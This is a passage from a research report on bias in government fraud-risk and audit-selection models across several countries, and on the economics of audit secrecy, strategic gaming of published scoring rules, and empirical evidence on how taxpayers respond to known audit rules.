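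Flags on Dutch applicants were wrong more often, but non-Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged because the model flagged a larger share of them. It flagged 53.0 percent of non-Dutch applicants, and 33.3 percent of those flags were wrong, so 17.7 percent of all non-Dutch applicants were wrongly flagged, compared with 13.7 percent of Dutch applicants. To match the Dutch rate while flagging as many non-Dutch applicants, the model would have had to be wrong in only 25.8 percent of its flags on them. That would have widened the gap with flags on Dutch applicants, 39.6 percent of which were wrong. The city chose to equalize wrong flags as a share of all applicants in each group because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

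To do this, it changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to applicants with Western nationalities and less to those with non-Western ones, and it did the reverse among cases with nothing to investigate. Before the change, the model wrongly flagged applicants with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as those with Western ones. Afterwards, the two groups' rates were nearly equal on the same test applications.

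The city then used the model on all incoming applications from June to August 2023, and the bias reversed. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22 percent more often than men. Investigations increased, but the share that found something worth investigating barely changed. The city shelved the project that November.

The city could have given every applicant an accurate explanation based on the model's 15 variables, and none of those explanations would have mentioned nationality or gender. It discovered the reversal by counting errors by group on live cases. Before the model, its caseworkers had wrongly investigated women more often than men, so dropping the model did not remove bias from selection.

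### Nationality in the Dutch childcare benefit model

The Dutch tax office, which also pays the childcare benefit, used a risk model to help choose which parents to investigate in the years before the scandal over false accusations. JUSTICE's *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021), a report by a British legal charity, cites the Dutch parliamentary inquiry's finding that dual nationality counted as a fraud risk. Braun and colleagues instead describe the variable as whether the recipient was a Dutch national. A parent with both Dutch and Turkish passports would count as a risk under the first description but not the second.

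A parliamentary committee and the data protection authority, which could demand internal records, examined this system. In December 2021, the authority fined the tax office €2.75 million over its handling of nationality data in childcare benefits. It later issued a separate fine over the fraud register. The tax office abandoned the model, although Braun and colleagues note that the extent of its role in the scandal remains unclear.

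Unlike in Amsterdam, a published list of variables would have exposed the problem at once. So would a truthful letter to one parent.

### Race and the American tax credit audits

The IRS does not record taxpayers' race, so its files do not directly show racial disparities in audits. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) estimated these disparities from about 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits, mostly for tax year 2014. The team included IRS and Treasury staff, which gave it access that no reporter has had.

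The researchers estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from first name, surname and neighborhood, then calculated the audit gap in two ways that bracket the true figure. The first method counts a taxpayer with a 60 percent probability as 0.6 of a Black taxpayer and 0.4 of a non-Black one, which blurs the two groups and understates the gap. The second fits a line through audit rates at each probability and compares its ends at 0 and 1. It overstates the gap if audits become more common as the estimated probability rises even among people of the same race, for example because they live in poorer neighborhoods. The researchers checked these conditions on taxpayers whose self-reported race they could obtain from other records.

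"Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits" found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of non-Black taxpayers. The gap was 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points, which implies audit rates of roughly 1.2 to 1.7 percent for Black taxpayers and about 0.4 percent for everyone else.

Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the earned income tax credit, and the IRS audits claimants heavily, but this explains only part of the gap in audit rates. The IRS audited Black claimants 2.9 to 4.4 times as often as other claimants. The gap also appeared among claimants who had underreported similar amounts of tax.

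To find the cause, the researchers trained their own selection models on nearly 72,000 random audits and changed what the models were meant to find. A model meant to find overclaimed credits, which is what the IRS had chosen to look for, selected Black claimants more often than others, while a model meant to find all underreported tax selected them less often. The claimants who underreport most tend to hide business income and are disproportionately non-Black. Mistakes about which children qualify for the credit appear more common on returns from Black claimants.

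That choice does not explain the whole disparity either, because the disparity was larger than the difference in overclaiming would explain. One possible reason is that data such as custody records predict eligibility less well for Black families. Targeting all underreported tax would also cost more, because audits of business income are more expensive, though those audits would uncover more unpaid tax.

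The IRS let some of the researchers see how it selects returns, on condition that they published nothing that would help taxpayers manipulate their risk of audit. They could still publish the racial gap and its main cause. Public scrutiny of the secret criteria's effects was therefore possible, but it depended on the agency's consent.

After an earlier version of the study appeared in January 2023, the IRS confirmed its general findings. In a September letter to Congress, Danny Werfel, then the commissioner, said the agency would substantially reduce mail audits of the credit in fiscal year 2024 and had changed how its risk score uses information about where children live. He expected the scoring change to reduce disparities and make audits more productive (Werfel 2023). He also announced trials of two other selection methods and promised to publish the results, but it is unclear whether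 the agency did. In his *Prepared Remarks* to a Treasury committee that month, he said the IRS used estimates of race only to study past audits and would never use them to select people.

### Britain: the department's own figures

In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) lets people who have just claimed Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, request an advance on their first payment. A model scores the requests and refers the riskiest to an official before any money goes out.

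The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) at first reported that its fairness analysis raised no immediate concerns but did not publish the results, according to Public Law Project's *DWP’s annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered*. The charity then obtained the 11-page analysis, dated February 2024, under freedom of information law. It showed statistically significant differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. The department had not tested for race or sex. It blacked out which age groups and nationalities fared worse, saying this information would help people game the system.

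After a parliamentary committee criticized the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), the department promised to publish its analyses of bias. In July 2025 it released figures for the following year in *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), including the kind of detail it had previously blacked out. In these figures, a ratio of 2 means twice the rate of the comparison group.

| Group | Comparison group | Referral by the model | Refusal by an official after referral |
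|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Reported an illness | Reported none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The department treats a high referral rate as reasonable if officials also refuse more of those referrals, as with the youngest group. By this test the model worked badly for people aged 55 to 65. Referrals of non-UK nationals were about as likely to be right as other referrals, but non-UK nationals were referred far more often. If officials refused 30 percent of referred UK nationals, they would have refused about 29 percent of referred non-UK nationals, who would therefore have faced a mistaken referral 2.3 times as often. The model fails the standard Amsterdam chose. All of these figures assume that the officials' refusals were correct.

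The department kept the model and said it would retrain it. It called the risk of unfair treatment minimal, because officials make every decision and a mistaken referral typically delays payment by one day. It also reported that the model finds fraud about three times as well as random selection. But the savings are small. Schofield (2025), the department's top official, put them at under £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 refused requests, in a letter to members of Parliament titled *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*.

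One of the department's safeguards makes it harder to tell claimants why they were selected. The department mixes the model's referrals with random ones and does not tell officials which are which, so that they examine the evidence without presuming fraud. The official handling a claim therefore cannot say whether the model selected it. The department's entry in the government's register of algorithmic tools, also titled *Universal Credit Advances Model*, does not disclose the model's design, its training data or how often the department uses it.

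The Independent Monitoring Authority, which protects the rights of EU citizens in Britain, also looked at the model, and closed its inquiry in August 2026 after the department showed it classified information. In *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), the authority said it was satisfied that nationality is not a factor in the model. That does not explain why the model referred foreigners 2.27 times as often. Other variables can stand in for nationality, as they did in Amsterdam, and a reviewer who checks only the list of variables will miss this.

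In October 2026 a member of Parliament asked how many claims such models had referred for investigation and what the rates were by protected group. The reply, recorded in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), was that the department does not use the models to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", and it gave no rates. A month later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing a model to choose existing claims for review, which would extend scoring from advances to the benefit itself.

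### Sweden: a refusal and a closed inquiry

Sweden's social insurance agency, Försäkringskassan, began using machine learning in 2013 to select claims for checks, including claims for a benefit paid to parents who stay home with a sick child. The agency refused to explain the model to reporters, saying the details could help people avoid detection. Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet instead analyzed records of past checks held by the inspectorate that supervises the agency. They reported in November 2024 that the model wrongly flagged women, people with foreign backgrounds, low earners and people without degrees more often than others. The model was also poor at finding men and wealthy people who had cheated, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*.

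The Swedish data protection authority (IMY) opened an inquiry in June 2025. Its letter to the agency, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, cited the reporters' article. In early September the agency replied that it had stopped using the model a little over a month earlier. IMY closed the case on November 18 without deciding whether the scoring had been lawful, because the processing it meant to examine had ended (*Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, 2025). An agency can therefore avoid a ruling on years of scoring by retiring the model during the inquiry. The parents whom the model wrongly flagged learned nothing official about the scoring.

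The agency told Computer Weekly that it had withdrawn the model to assess whether it complied with the EU's AI Act. It had no plans to bring the model back, because employers now report absences to the agency, and it expected those reports to be fairly accurate. A check based on these reports is also easier to explain, because an official can tell a parent that an employer recorded them at work on a day they claimed for, and the parent can respond to that.

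### What a letter to each person would have shown

Most of the problems in these six systems became visible only when someone compared many people.

| System | What outsiders examined | Would individual explanations have revealed the problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Rotterdam | Code, model and training data, without outcomes | Partly: the use of gender and language, but not the weak accuracy or the missing young people |
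| Amsterdam | Error counts that the city calculated for them | No |
| Dutch childcare benefit | Internal records | Yes, if they listed nationality |
| American tax credit | Returns and audits, with estimated race | No |
| British advances | The department's own ratios | No, if nationality is not a variable |
| Sweden | Records of past checks | Unclear, because the variables are secret |

An explanation can name the right variable and still make its effect look trivial. A woman in Rotterdam could have learned, accurately, that her gender raised her score by about 0.02. Because many people scored close to the cut-off, that difference was enough for the model to flag a quarter more people when everyone was a woman. An American claimant could have learned that the IRS doubted whether a child lived with them. That would have been true and would have helped them answer the letter, but it would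 not have told them that the IRS had chosen to look for this kind of error rather than hidden business income.

Even if claimants pooled their letters, perhaps with help from a union or charity, the letters alone would not show whether the model selects a group too often. Only people selected for audit would have letters, and claimants would also need to know how many similar people the model did not select. The agency has that figure, but claimants don't.

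The seven levels of disclosure describe the model and the person but don't include error rates by group. An agency could therefore reach all seven without the public being able to judge whether its selection is fair. Publishing error rates would also help cheats little, since few people can change their age or nationality to lower a score. The British department's argument for hiding them is strongest for fraudsters who invent identities and could choose an age that lowers their score, but the department published the ratios a few months later.

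Group figures cannot replace individual explanations, however, because they do not help anyone correct a mistake in their own file.

### The systems that nobody outside has examined

These six cases cannot show how common biased scoring is, because reporters look for systems they already suspect and can examine only those they can get access to. Lighthouse Reports made Rotterdam the center of its series because the city gave it access, and it attributed Amsterdam's openness to that city's work on fairness. Feathers (2023), in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, notes that most municipalities are less forthcoming than Rotterdam. The systems that stay closed could be worse than these six if agencies that expect to do well are readier to open their files, or better if reporters mainly pursue the agencies with the most complaints.

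It is also hard to tell how much outside scrutiny changed. Rotterdam and Amsterdam had stopped using their models before the reporters published, and Britain kept its model. The Swedish agency stopped using its model during an inquiry but gave other reasons for doing so. The IRS gave the clearest response, citing the study when it changed its audits.

Some agencies may not know how their own models treat different groups. Guglyuvatyy cites a finding by Australia's audit office that 74 percent of the AI models in use at the country's tax office lacked completed data ethics assessments.

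## Economic theory of secrecy and gaming

The Swedish agency and the British department both withheld details of their models for fear that people would use those details to avoid detection. Economists and computer scientists have modeled this behavior formally, and their results show when the fear is justified and for which kinds of disclosure.

### The argument for secrecy

A would-be evader weighs the tax saved against the expected penalty. Suppose someone could hide income on which they owe tax of T, and an audit, which has probability p, would make them pay the tax plus a penalty of θT. The expected gain from hiding the income is (1 − p)T − pθT, or T × [1 − p(1 + θ)]. The gain is positive when p is below 1/(1 + θ). If the penalty is nine times the tax, the break-even chance of an audit is 10 percent.

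Suppose 1,000 self-employed people face that penalty and could each hide €1,000 of tax, and the agency can audit 100 of them. If nobody knows how the agency chooses, each person expects a 10 percent chance of an audit, which is just enough to keep them honest, even if the agency audits only the 200 builders among them. If the agency discloses this, the builders face a 50 percent chance and stay honest, but the other 800 can cheat without risk.

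Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, find this argument in the work of the legal scholars Bernard Harcourt and Tal Zarsky. They also explain why a model might make the problem worse. An official may notice a trick and discount it, but a model always gives the same answer for the same data, and a trick that beats it works on every case it scores.

Publishing an audit model could also hurt honest people by shifting audits to them from well-advised cheats. *The Algorithm Game* (Bambauer and Zarsky, 2018) gives the example of police who look for drug couriers by signs such as a single key on the key ring. Innocent drivers risk only a short delay, so they have little reason to learn the signs, while large gangs have a strong reason to. Once the gangs adapt, a larger share of the drivers police stop are innocent.

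### When announcing the rule deters more

The example of the 1,000 people depends on an extremely harsh penalty. In *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2004) works out what happens without one by comparing auditors with traffic police. If there are few police and they hide, drivers speed everywhere, but if drivers know where the police are, they at least slow down there.

Suppose an agency audits G of Z people, each of whom could save V in tax by cheating and would pay a total of K if caught. If the agency keeps its targets secret, everyone cheats when KG/Z < V. Announcing the targets deters more cheating when KG/Z < V < K, because the people named then comply. Lazear applies the formula to items on a return, but the arithmetic is the same for people.

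If the penalty is half the tax, K is €1,500 and KG/Z is only €150, less than the €1,000 each person can save by cheating, so all 1,000 people cheat under secrecy. If the agency names the 100 people it will audit, those 100 pay honestly. Secrecy still brings in more money, because the 100 people caught pay €150,000 in tax and penalties, while the 100 named in advance pay €100,000. Lazear points out that this conflict between deterrence and revenue arises only when auditors are scarce. When they are plentiful, secrecy deters more cheating and also brings in more money.

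An agency can also announce a group and choose at random within it, as the California Highway Patrol did in 2004 when it said it would look for drunk drivers on one stretch of highway. If the agency in the example announces a group of 150 and audits 100 of them, each taxpayer in the group faces a 67 percent chance of audit, the break-even point for this penalty. All 150 then pay honestly, and the agency collects €150,000, as much as under secrecy. Spain's published guidelines resemble this policy because they name areas of attention but keep the choice of taxpayers secret.

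Audit rates are usually far below the break-even point. At a rate of roughly 1.7 percent, the highest estimate for Black taxpayers in the United States, the penalty would have to be nearly 60 times the tax for evasion to break even. By this arithmetic, secrecy should deter almost nobody, yet most people pay most of their tax. One explanation is that they have little opportunity to cheat. In Denmark, Kleven, Kreiner and Saez found high compliance overall but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer reports. Secrecy matters to the extent that people overestimate their chance of an audit or fear the uncertainty itself. Lazear's model cannot be used to measure either effect, because it assumes people know the odds.

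### A cut-off that works only if people know it

Economists have also asked which audit rule an agency should choose if it can announce the rule and stick to it. Reinganum and Wilde (1985), in *Income tax compliance in a principal-agent framework*, compared random audits with a cut-off rule, under which the agency audits everyone who reports income below a set level and no one else. They found that random audits never do better than a cut-off rule and sometimes do worse.

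Suppose five people earn €10,000, €20,000, €30,000, €50,000 and €100,000. The tax rate is 20 percent, the penalty equals the evaded tax, and the agency can audit only one person. Evasion is profitable on average if the chance of an audit is below 50 percent. If the agency picks one person at random, each faces a 20 percent chance, so all five report nothing. The agency collects an average of €16,800 from the person it audits.

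Now the agency announces that it will audit one of the people who report less than €30,000. The two lowest earners face a 50 percent chance of an audit, so they gain nothing by lying, and they report honestly. Everyone else reports €30,000, because that is the lowest income they can report without risking an audit. The agency collects €24,000, still with one audit.

This result confirms part of the case for secrecy, because everyone who can report just past the known cut-off does so, and the agency loses €18,000 of the €42,000 due. The tax also becomes regressive, with the lowest earner paying 20 percent of their income and the highest 6 percent, and the only people the agency audits are low earners who told the truth. An agency can reduce this disparity by sorting taxpayers into groups with similar incomes, for example by trade, and setting a cut-off for each.

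A threshold rule for audits brings in more money than random audits only because people know the rule. According to DiGregorio and Paradisi (2022), theory generally favors disclosing the threshold, provided that the agency can commit to it in advance and taxpayers care only about the average outcome. They list Australia, Greece, Mexico, France and Israel among the countries that have disclosed some audit rules.

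Keeping that commitment is difficult. Engineering & Science (1986), Caltech's magazine, describes the people who get audited under a cut-off as "those with no incentive to lie". The audits find nothing, but if the agency stopped doing them, people could safely underreport. An agency that trains a risk score on past audits would be tempted to make that mistake, because its audits of low reports would have found no errors.

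If an agency decides whom to audit only after the returns arrive, as it does when it ranks them by risk, one version of the theory predicts instead that everyone hides a little income, just enough for an audit to cover its cost. With the same tax and penalty and an audit that costs €300, that amount is €750.

### Lowering the score instead of paying the tax

A risk score combines many figures, whereas a cut-off on reported income uses one, which the taxpayer supplies. People may be able to change some of the figures in a score without changing what they owe. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game between a Jury, which publishes a rule for sorting people, and a Contestant, who sees the rule and may alter their own data at a cost. The Jury wants to classify people correctly according to their original data.

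A person will change their data to avoid an audit if doing so costs less than the audit would. Suppose an audit costs an honest household €80 in time and worry, and lowering its score by 0.01 costs €10. If the office announces a threshold of 0.35, every household that scores up to 0.43 will get below it. Hardt and colleagues propose setting a lower threshold to allow for this. If the office sets it at 0.27, only households that originally scored below 0.35 can get under it, so the office selects the same people it would have selected if nobody had changed anything.

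Under this solution, honest households with original scores between 0.27 and 0.35 must spend up to €80 to avoid an audit they would never have faced. The solution also works only if everyone gains about the same from avoiding an audit. A household hiding €1,000 of tax saves far more than €80 by avoiding one, so it will make much larger changes, and the office cannot shift the threshold far enough to catch it without selecting nearly everyone.

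Hardt and colleagues found efficient ways to compute a nearly optimal rule when a person's cost of changing their data splits into a part that depends on where they start and a part that depends on where they end up. For arbitrary costs, they proved that finding even an approximately optimal rule is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. A more practical option for an agency is to choose variables that are hard to change.

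### Which variables people can game

In an example from Bambauer and Zarsky, someone who puts a fitness tracker on a dog is gaming a health score, while someone who starts to exercise is not. The danger of disclosure therefore depends on what a person must do to lower their risk score.

| Kind of variable | Example | How to lower the score | Danger of disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habits that cost nothing to change | Date of the last email to the office | Change the habit | High |
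| Facts only the person reports | A grown-up son at home, cash income | Lie, or really change the fact | Moderate |
| Mismatches between records | Savings the tax office knows about but the municipality does not | Correct the record, or hide the money better | Low, and often useful |
| Facts that others report | Wages reported by an employer | Really change the fact, or collude with the employer | Low |
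| Fixed facts and past events | Age, benefits paid over the last two years | Nothing works now | None |

Disclosing that a risk score uses self-reported facts is moderately dangerous because it shows people who were already willing to lie which lies would help them. But agencies usually reveal much of this already, since people can guess that the answer matters when a form asks who lives in the home.

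A model built entirely from fixed facts would be safe to publish, but people could not lower their scores by behaving well. Bambauer and Zarsky warn that using variables that are hard to change, such as neighborhood, income or occupation, may shift errors to people who are poorer or live in worse areas. The French agency faced this trade-off when it dropped logins as a variable and kept the household's economic situation.

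Ideally, an agency would score people on variables they can change only by becoming more compliant. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents To Invest Effort Strategically?*, determine when a published rule can lead people to behave as the evaluator wants. In their model, people divide their effort among activities, each of which affects what the evaluator can observe. If a person can improve their observed results by moving effort from the activity the evaluator wants to one it doesn't, no rule based on those results can bring about the desired behavior.

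Suppose a model lowers a café owner's risk score when the declared costs match the industry average. Copying the average takes less effort than sorting receipts and produces a closer match, so no weight on this variable will encourage good bookkeeping. If the model instead compares the owner's declared purchases with invoices that suppliers report, keeping accurate records becomes the easiest way to get a low score.

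### Two legal views of gaming

Bambauer and Zarsky treat gaming as something everybody does, and distinguish four kinds. People can avoid being scored at all, change their behavior, falsify the data, or flood the system with misleading signals. Designers respond with more data, more complex models, random elements, frequent changes and less transparency. Bambauer and Zarsky do not say whether the designers or the people gaming the system should prevail. Gaming gives people some control over how others judge them, but it usually makes the results less accurate and wastes effort on both sides. The people with the most information and the fewest scruples benefit most.

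Cofone and Strandburg think blanket warnings about gaming are exaggerated. They separate three links in a scoring system: from the recorded data to a person's real characteristics, from those characteristics to the predicted outcome, and from that outcome to what the agency cares about. Nobody outside the agency can change the last link. Knowing that the French model predicts overpayments of at least €600 doesn't help anyone lower their score, so Cofone and Strandburg argue that agencies should generally disclose what a model predicts. They also consider falsified data a minor threat when the data come from third parties.

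They expect the remaining strategy, altered conduct, to be difficult when a model has many variables, because a person would have to coordinate several changes. This protection is weaker when the agency publishes its code, since a tax preparer's software could test thousands of versions of a return and pick the one with the lowest score. Their argument about the predicted outcome is also incomplete because it covers people who want a lower score but not Harcourt's concern, which is about people who learn that the agency is looking for something else. For example, if an agency announced that its model was built to find overclaimed credits, people hiding business income would have less reason to fear an audit.

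Cofone and Strandburg add that agencies have interests of their own. A model that relies on weak indicators is easier to game, so the agency has a genuine reason to keep it secret, but secrecy also hides the weakness. An agency that could replace a weak indicator with a better one should not be able to cite gaming as a reason to keep the weak one secret.

Some behavior that looks like gaming may improve decisions. Cofone and Strandburg suggest that a person who evades a biased rule can correct its error, for example by changing a name on a job application to avoid racial bias. A woman who hid her gender from Rotterdam's welfare model would have had a similar justification. Van den Boom goes further in *The right to game AI-systems*, arguing that gaming in insurance, health and welfare should count as a legitimate form of contestation. The proposal is deliberately speculative and hard to apply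 to audits, because an agency cannot easily distinguish a person correcting an unfair score from one hiding an overpayment until it has audited both.

### What each level of disclosure gives away

The seven levels of disclosure carry different risks. Revealing that a model exists (level 1) doesn't help anyone game it. Its purpose and data sources (level 2) are mostly safe to disclose, but they can show what the agency doesn't monitor. If a tax office lists employers and banks as its sources, a trader who is paid in cash learns that the office has no independent record of that income.

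A list of variables (level 3) is dangerous only if it includes habits that are easy to change. Even then, Cofone and Strandburg expect people to struggle to use the list if they don't know how the variables combine. Weights or code (level 4) show how they combine and which change lowers the score most. The threshold (level 5) is useless to an evader who cannot calculate a score, but together with the weights it shows exactly how much to change, as the cut-off did for the three highest earners. The riskiest disclosure is therefore both the weights and the fixed threshold of a model whose variables are easy to change.

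Disclosing a personal score (level 6) does little harm if the agency supplies it once, after the return is filed. If people could see the score while filling in the form, they could change one entry at a time and see how the score changed. The reasons for a score (level 7) also come too late to affect the audit they explain. They could help someone avoid an audit the next year, but if the reason is a mismatch with an employer's figures, the simplest way to do that is to report the right figure.

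### When people guess at a secret rule

Secrecy doesn't stop people from trying to influence their score. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies a lender that designs its rule to withstand gaming but keeps it secret. Applicants try to guess the rule from the results of people they know. The "price of opacity" is the lender's error rate when applicants guess, minus its error rate when they know the rule.

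Secrecy can greatly reduce accuracy even when people guess the rule well. People change their data just enough to pass the rule as they understand it, so many end up close to the boundary, where a small mistake about its position changes the result. Ghalme and colleagues prove that secrecy must reduce accuracy if the share of people whose result depends on whether they know the rule is more than twice the error rate of the lender's rule when everyone knows it.

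They tested this on 20,222 loan applications from the lending platform Prosper, simulating how applicants would change six details such as their available credit. When applicants knew the rule, its accuracy was close to the 84 percent that an ordinary model achieved on unmanipulated data. When each applicant had seen only a few other applicants' results, secrecy lowered accuracy by about 9 percentage points, and after 4,096 results it still lowered accuracy by about 4. About half of the qualified applicants who would have been approved under a published rule were refused when they had little information. One simulated applicant would have received the loan with her true details, but she misjudged the rule, changed them and was refused.

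The result applies only partly to audits. The lender had already raised its standard because it expected gaming, so applicants who misjudged the standard fell short. An agency that relies on secrecy usually hasn't made that adjustment. Taxpayers also have less to learn from, because audits are rare and agencies seldom state in their letters whether a model was involved. Ghalme and colleagues note that secrecy can also improve accuracy. Their point about unequal information does apply to audits, since an accountant with hundreds of clients can see which returns attract audits, unlike a family that files its own return.

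Recent theory no longer assumes that people see the rule. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) considers people who arrive one after another, each able to make only certain changes to their data, and assumes they will try to improve their result whether or not the decision-maker reveals the rule. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends Kleinberg and Raghavan's question to people who only partly understand the rule, or how one thing they do affects another. In the model, they put in enough effort to pass with a reasonably high probability. In an audit system, such people would probably leave a margin for error, some by keeping better records than they need and others by giving up benefits they are entitled to because claiming them might look suspicious.

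### Remedies that reduce the conflict

Agencies can make disclosure safer by replacing the sharp audit threshold with a chance of audit that rises with the score. If an office audits every household above 0.35 and none below, moving from 0.36 to 0.34 saves an honest household the full €80. If the chance of an audit instead rises evenly from zero at a score of 0.2 to certainty at 0.5, the same move cuts it only from 53 to 47 percent. That saves the household about €5 on average, less than the €20 the move costs. The office would have to accept sometimes auditing one household while skipping another with a higher score.

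Purely random audits also give everyone some risk, though by the evader's arithmetic a 1 percent chance deters few people who are ready to cheat. As with the French model, they are more valuable as a test for gaming. If a published model predicts large errors in 5 percent of low-scoring files, officials should find about 50 in 1,000 such files chosen at random. If they find 80, the gap is more than four times what chance would typically produce, and the office can examine those 80 files to find out what has changed.

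Retraining reduces the benefit of gaming. If cheats learn to avoid a pattern, it no longer predicts errors, and a new model gives it less weight. An agency has to retrain on random audits, as France's does, or it will miss people who evaded the old model. Bambauer and Zarsky caution that frequent changes favor the most dedicated gamers, who can keep working out each new version. Frequent changes also make explanations less useful, because an account of what would have spared a household an audit is wrong once the model changes.

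Third-party data addresses the cause of gaming more directly and makes the risk score's weights safer to publish. But it does little about cash income, and collecting more of it conflicts with the data limits the SyRI court applied.

An agency can also publish its models once it stops using them, as the French agency did with its 2010 and 2014 versions. An old model helps cheats only through the variables it shares with the new one, so an agency that retrains often can publish sooner. If an agency keeps nearly the same variables for ten years, publishing the old model reveals almost as much as publishing the current one. But people selected by the old model may learn how it worked only after the deadline to appeal.

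## Experiments and natural experiments with known audit rules

Models of gaming depend on assumptions about what people know and how they calculate, so their predictions need testing. Researchers have run laboratory games and studied how real taxpayers respond to letters and how firms behave around public thresholds. Nearly all of this work concerns either the chance of an audit or a single cut-off. Italy comes closest to publishing an individual risk score, because small businesses there can see their own score before they file.

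### Uncertain odds in the laboratory

In a typical laboratory experiment, players receive an income, decide how much of it to report, pay tax on that amount and face a random audit with a penalty for whatever they hid. The experimenter can change what the players know while keeping everything else the same. In 1982 Spicer and Thomas told some players the exact audit rate, gave others a vague description and told the rest nothing. The link between a higher audit rate and less evasion weakened as the information became less precise. An agency therefore has a reason to publish its audit rate if the rate is high and to stay vague if it is low.

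Alm, Jackson and McKee tested uncertainty more directly in *Institutional Uncertainty and Taxpayer Compliance* (1992). They kept the average audit rate the same but made the rate uncertain. Players reported more income under uncertainty when their taxes bought nothing for the group, but less when the taxes paid for something they shared. Real taxes pay for shared things, so this experiment only partly supports the idea that uncertainty about audits deters underreporting.

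In a later experiment, Alm and McKee's *Audit Certainty, Audit Productivity, and Taxpayer Compliance*, players reported more income when told they would be audited and less when told they would not be, and overall compliance fell. If an agency publishes its selection criteria, people who learn that they fall outside them could also report less.

A message can change behavior even when it contains no information. Di Bartolomeo, Fedeli and Papa (2026), in *Nudging Tax Compliance*, found that a short reminder, with no change in the audit rate, cut the probability of evasion by about 16 percentage points. Warnings of a higher audit rate added little once the researchers had accounted for the rate itself. A study that compares people who got a letter about audits with people who got none may therefore measure the effect of being contacted.

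### Letters that raise the expected chance of an audit

In 1995 Minnesota sent letters to 1,724 randomly chosen taxpayers, telling them it would closely examine the returns they were about to file. Slemrod, Blumenthal and Christian (2001) compared them with taxpayers who received no letter. Among people with low and middle incomes, the letter raised tax payments, and the effect was much stronger for those with more opportunity to evade, such as those with business or farm income. High-income recipients reported sharply less tax than the comparison group. One explanation is that people with good advisers treat a return as an opening bid in a negotiation.

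The Danish experiment by Kleven and colleagues (2011) included more than 40,000 people. The tax agency sent letters telling some of them that it would certainly audit them, and others that it would audit half of their group. The letters raised the income that people reported themselves, and the letters announcing a certain audit raised it more. They did not change the income that employers and banks reported. Disclosure about audits can therefore have a large effect, good or bad, only on figures that the taxpayer controls.

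Uruguay's tax authority wrote to 20,440 small and medium-sized firms, which together paid more than $200 million in taxes a year. Some letters gave the firm figures on the chance of an audit and the size of the penalty. *Tax Audits as Scarecrows* (Bérgolo, Ceni and colleagues, 2017) reports that these firms paid roughly 6 percent more value-added tax. But firms given a higher figure did not pay more than firms given a lower one, and many had overestimated the risk beforehand. The researchers concluded that messages about audits frighten people, who then give little weight to the probability. If so, an agency might lose less revenue than theory predicts by admitting that audits are rare.

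All three governments disclosed how likely an audit was, but not what triggers one. One version of the Uruguayan letter came closest, stating that evasion doubled a firm's chance of an audit. This reveals that selection is targeted, but not how. The letters also went only to limited groups. Di Gregorio, Paradisi and Sartori (2024), in *Audit Rule Disclosure and Tax Compliance*, caution that such threats might not stay credible if sent to everyone.

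Tax agencies seldom write to people to say that they are unlikely to be audited, but publishing a risk model would reveal this to many people. Two Italian studies give some idea of the effect. Until 2005, small businesses that adopted stricter accounting standards had a particularly low chance of an audit, and the government repealed this privilege in 2006. Santoro (2017), in *Do small businesses respond to a change in tax audit rules?*, used data on 71,000 businesses from 2005 to 2008 and found that reported profits and turnover rose among those most likely to see the repeal as an increase in risk. Santoro and Fiorio (2011), in *Taxpayer Behavior When Audit Rules Are Known*, studied 23,000 manufacturing firms in tax year 2005 and found that taxpayers who knew their audit risk had fallen tended to report less.

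### Spanish firms that stay below €6 million

Spain keeps its inspection plans secret, but firms know that a special unit monitors companies that report more than €6 million in revenue. Those companies face more frequent audits and more demands for information. To test whether firms react to this cut-off, researchers estimate how many would report each level of revenue without it, then look for an unexplained cluster next to it, which economists call bunching.

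Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2018), in *Under the Radar*, found a cluster of Spanish firms reporting revenue just below €6 million, the threshold for monitoring by the Large Taxpayers' Unit. An earlier version, *Firms' Responses to Tax Enforcement Strategies* (2013), used accounts from 1999 to 2007 for almost all Spanish firms. It estimated that firms cut their reported revenue by up to 7.5 percent to avoid the unit, so some firms below the threshold would otherwise have reported almost €6.5 million.

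Bunching was stronger in sectors where transactions leave more of a paper trail, plausibly because the unit can check those firms more effectively, which gives them more reason to avoid the unit. Some firms may have wanted only to escape the extra paperwork, so the cluster may not consist only of tax evaders. The bunching is still clear evidence that firms adjust a self-reported figure to a known threshold.

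### Italy's sector studies

Spain's threshold encourages firms to report less because the audit risk is higher above it. From 1998, Italy used a system called the sector studies, which set a different threshold for each business, with the higher risk below it. The system covered self-employed people and firms with revenue of up to €5.2 million.

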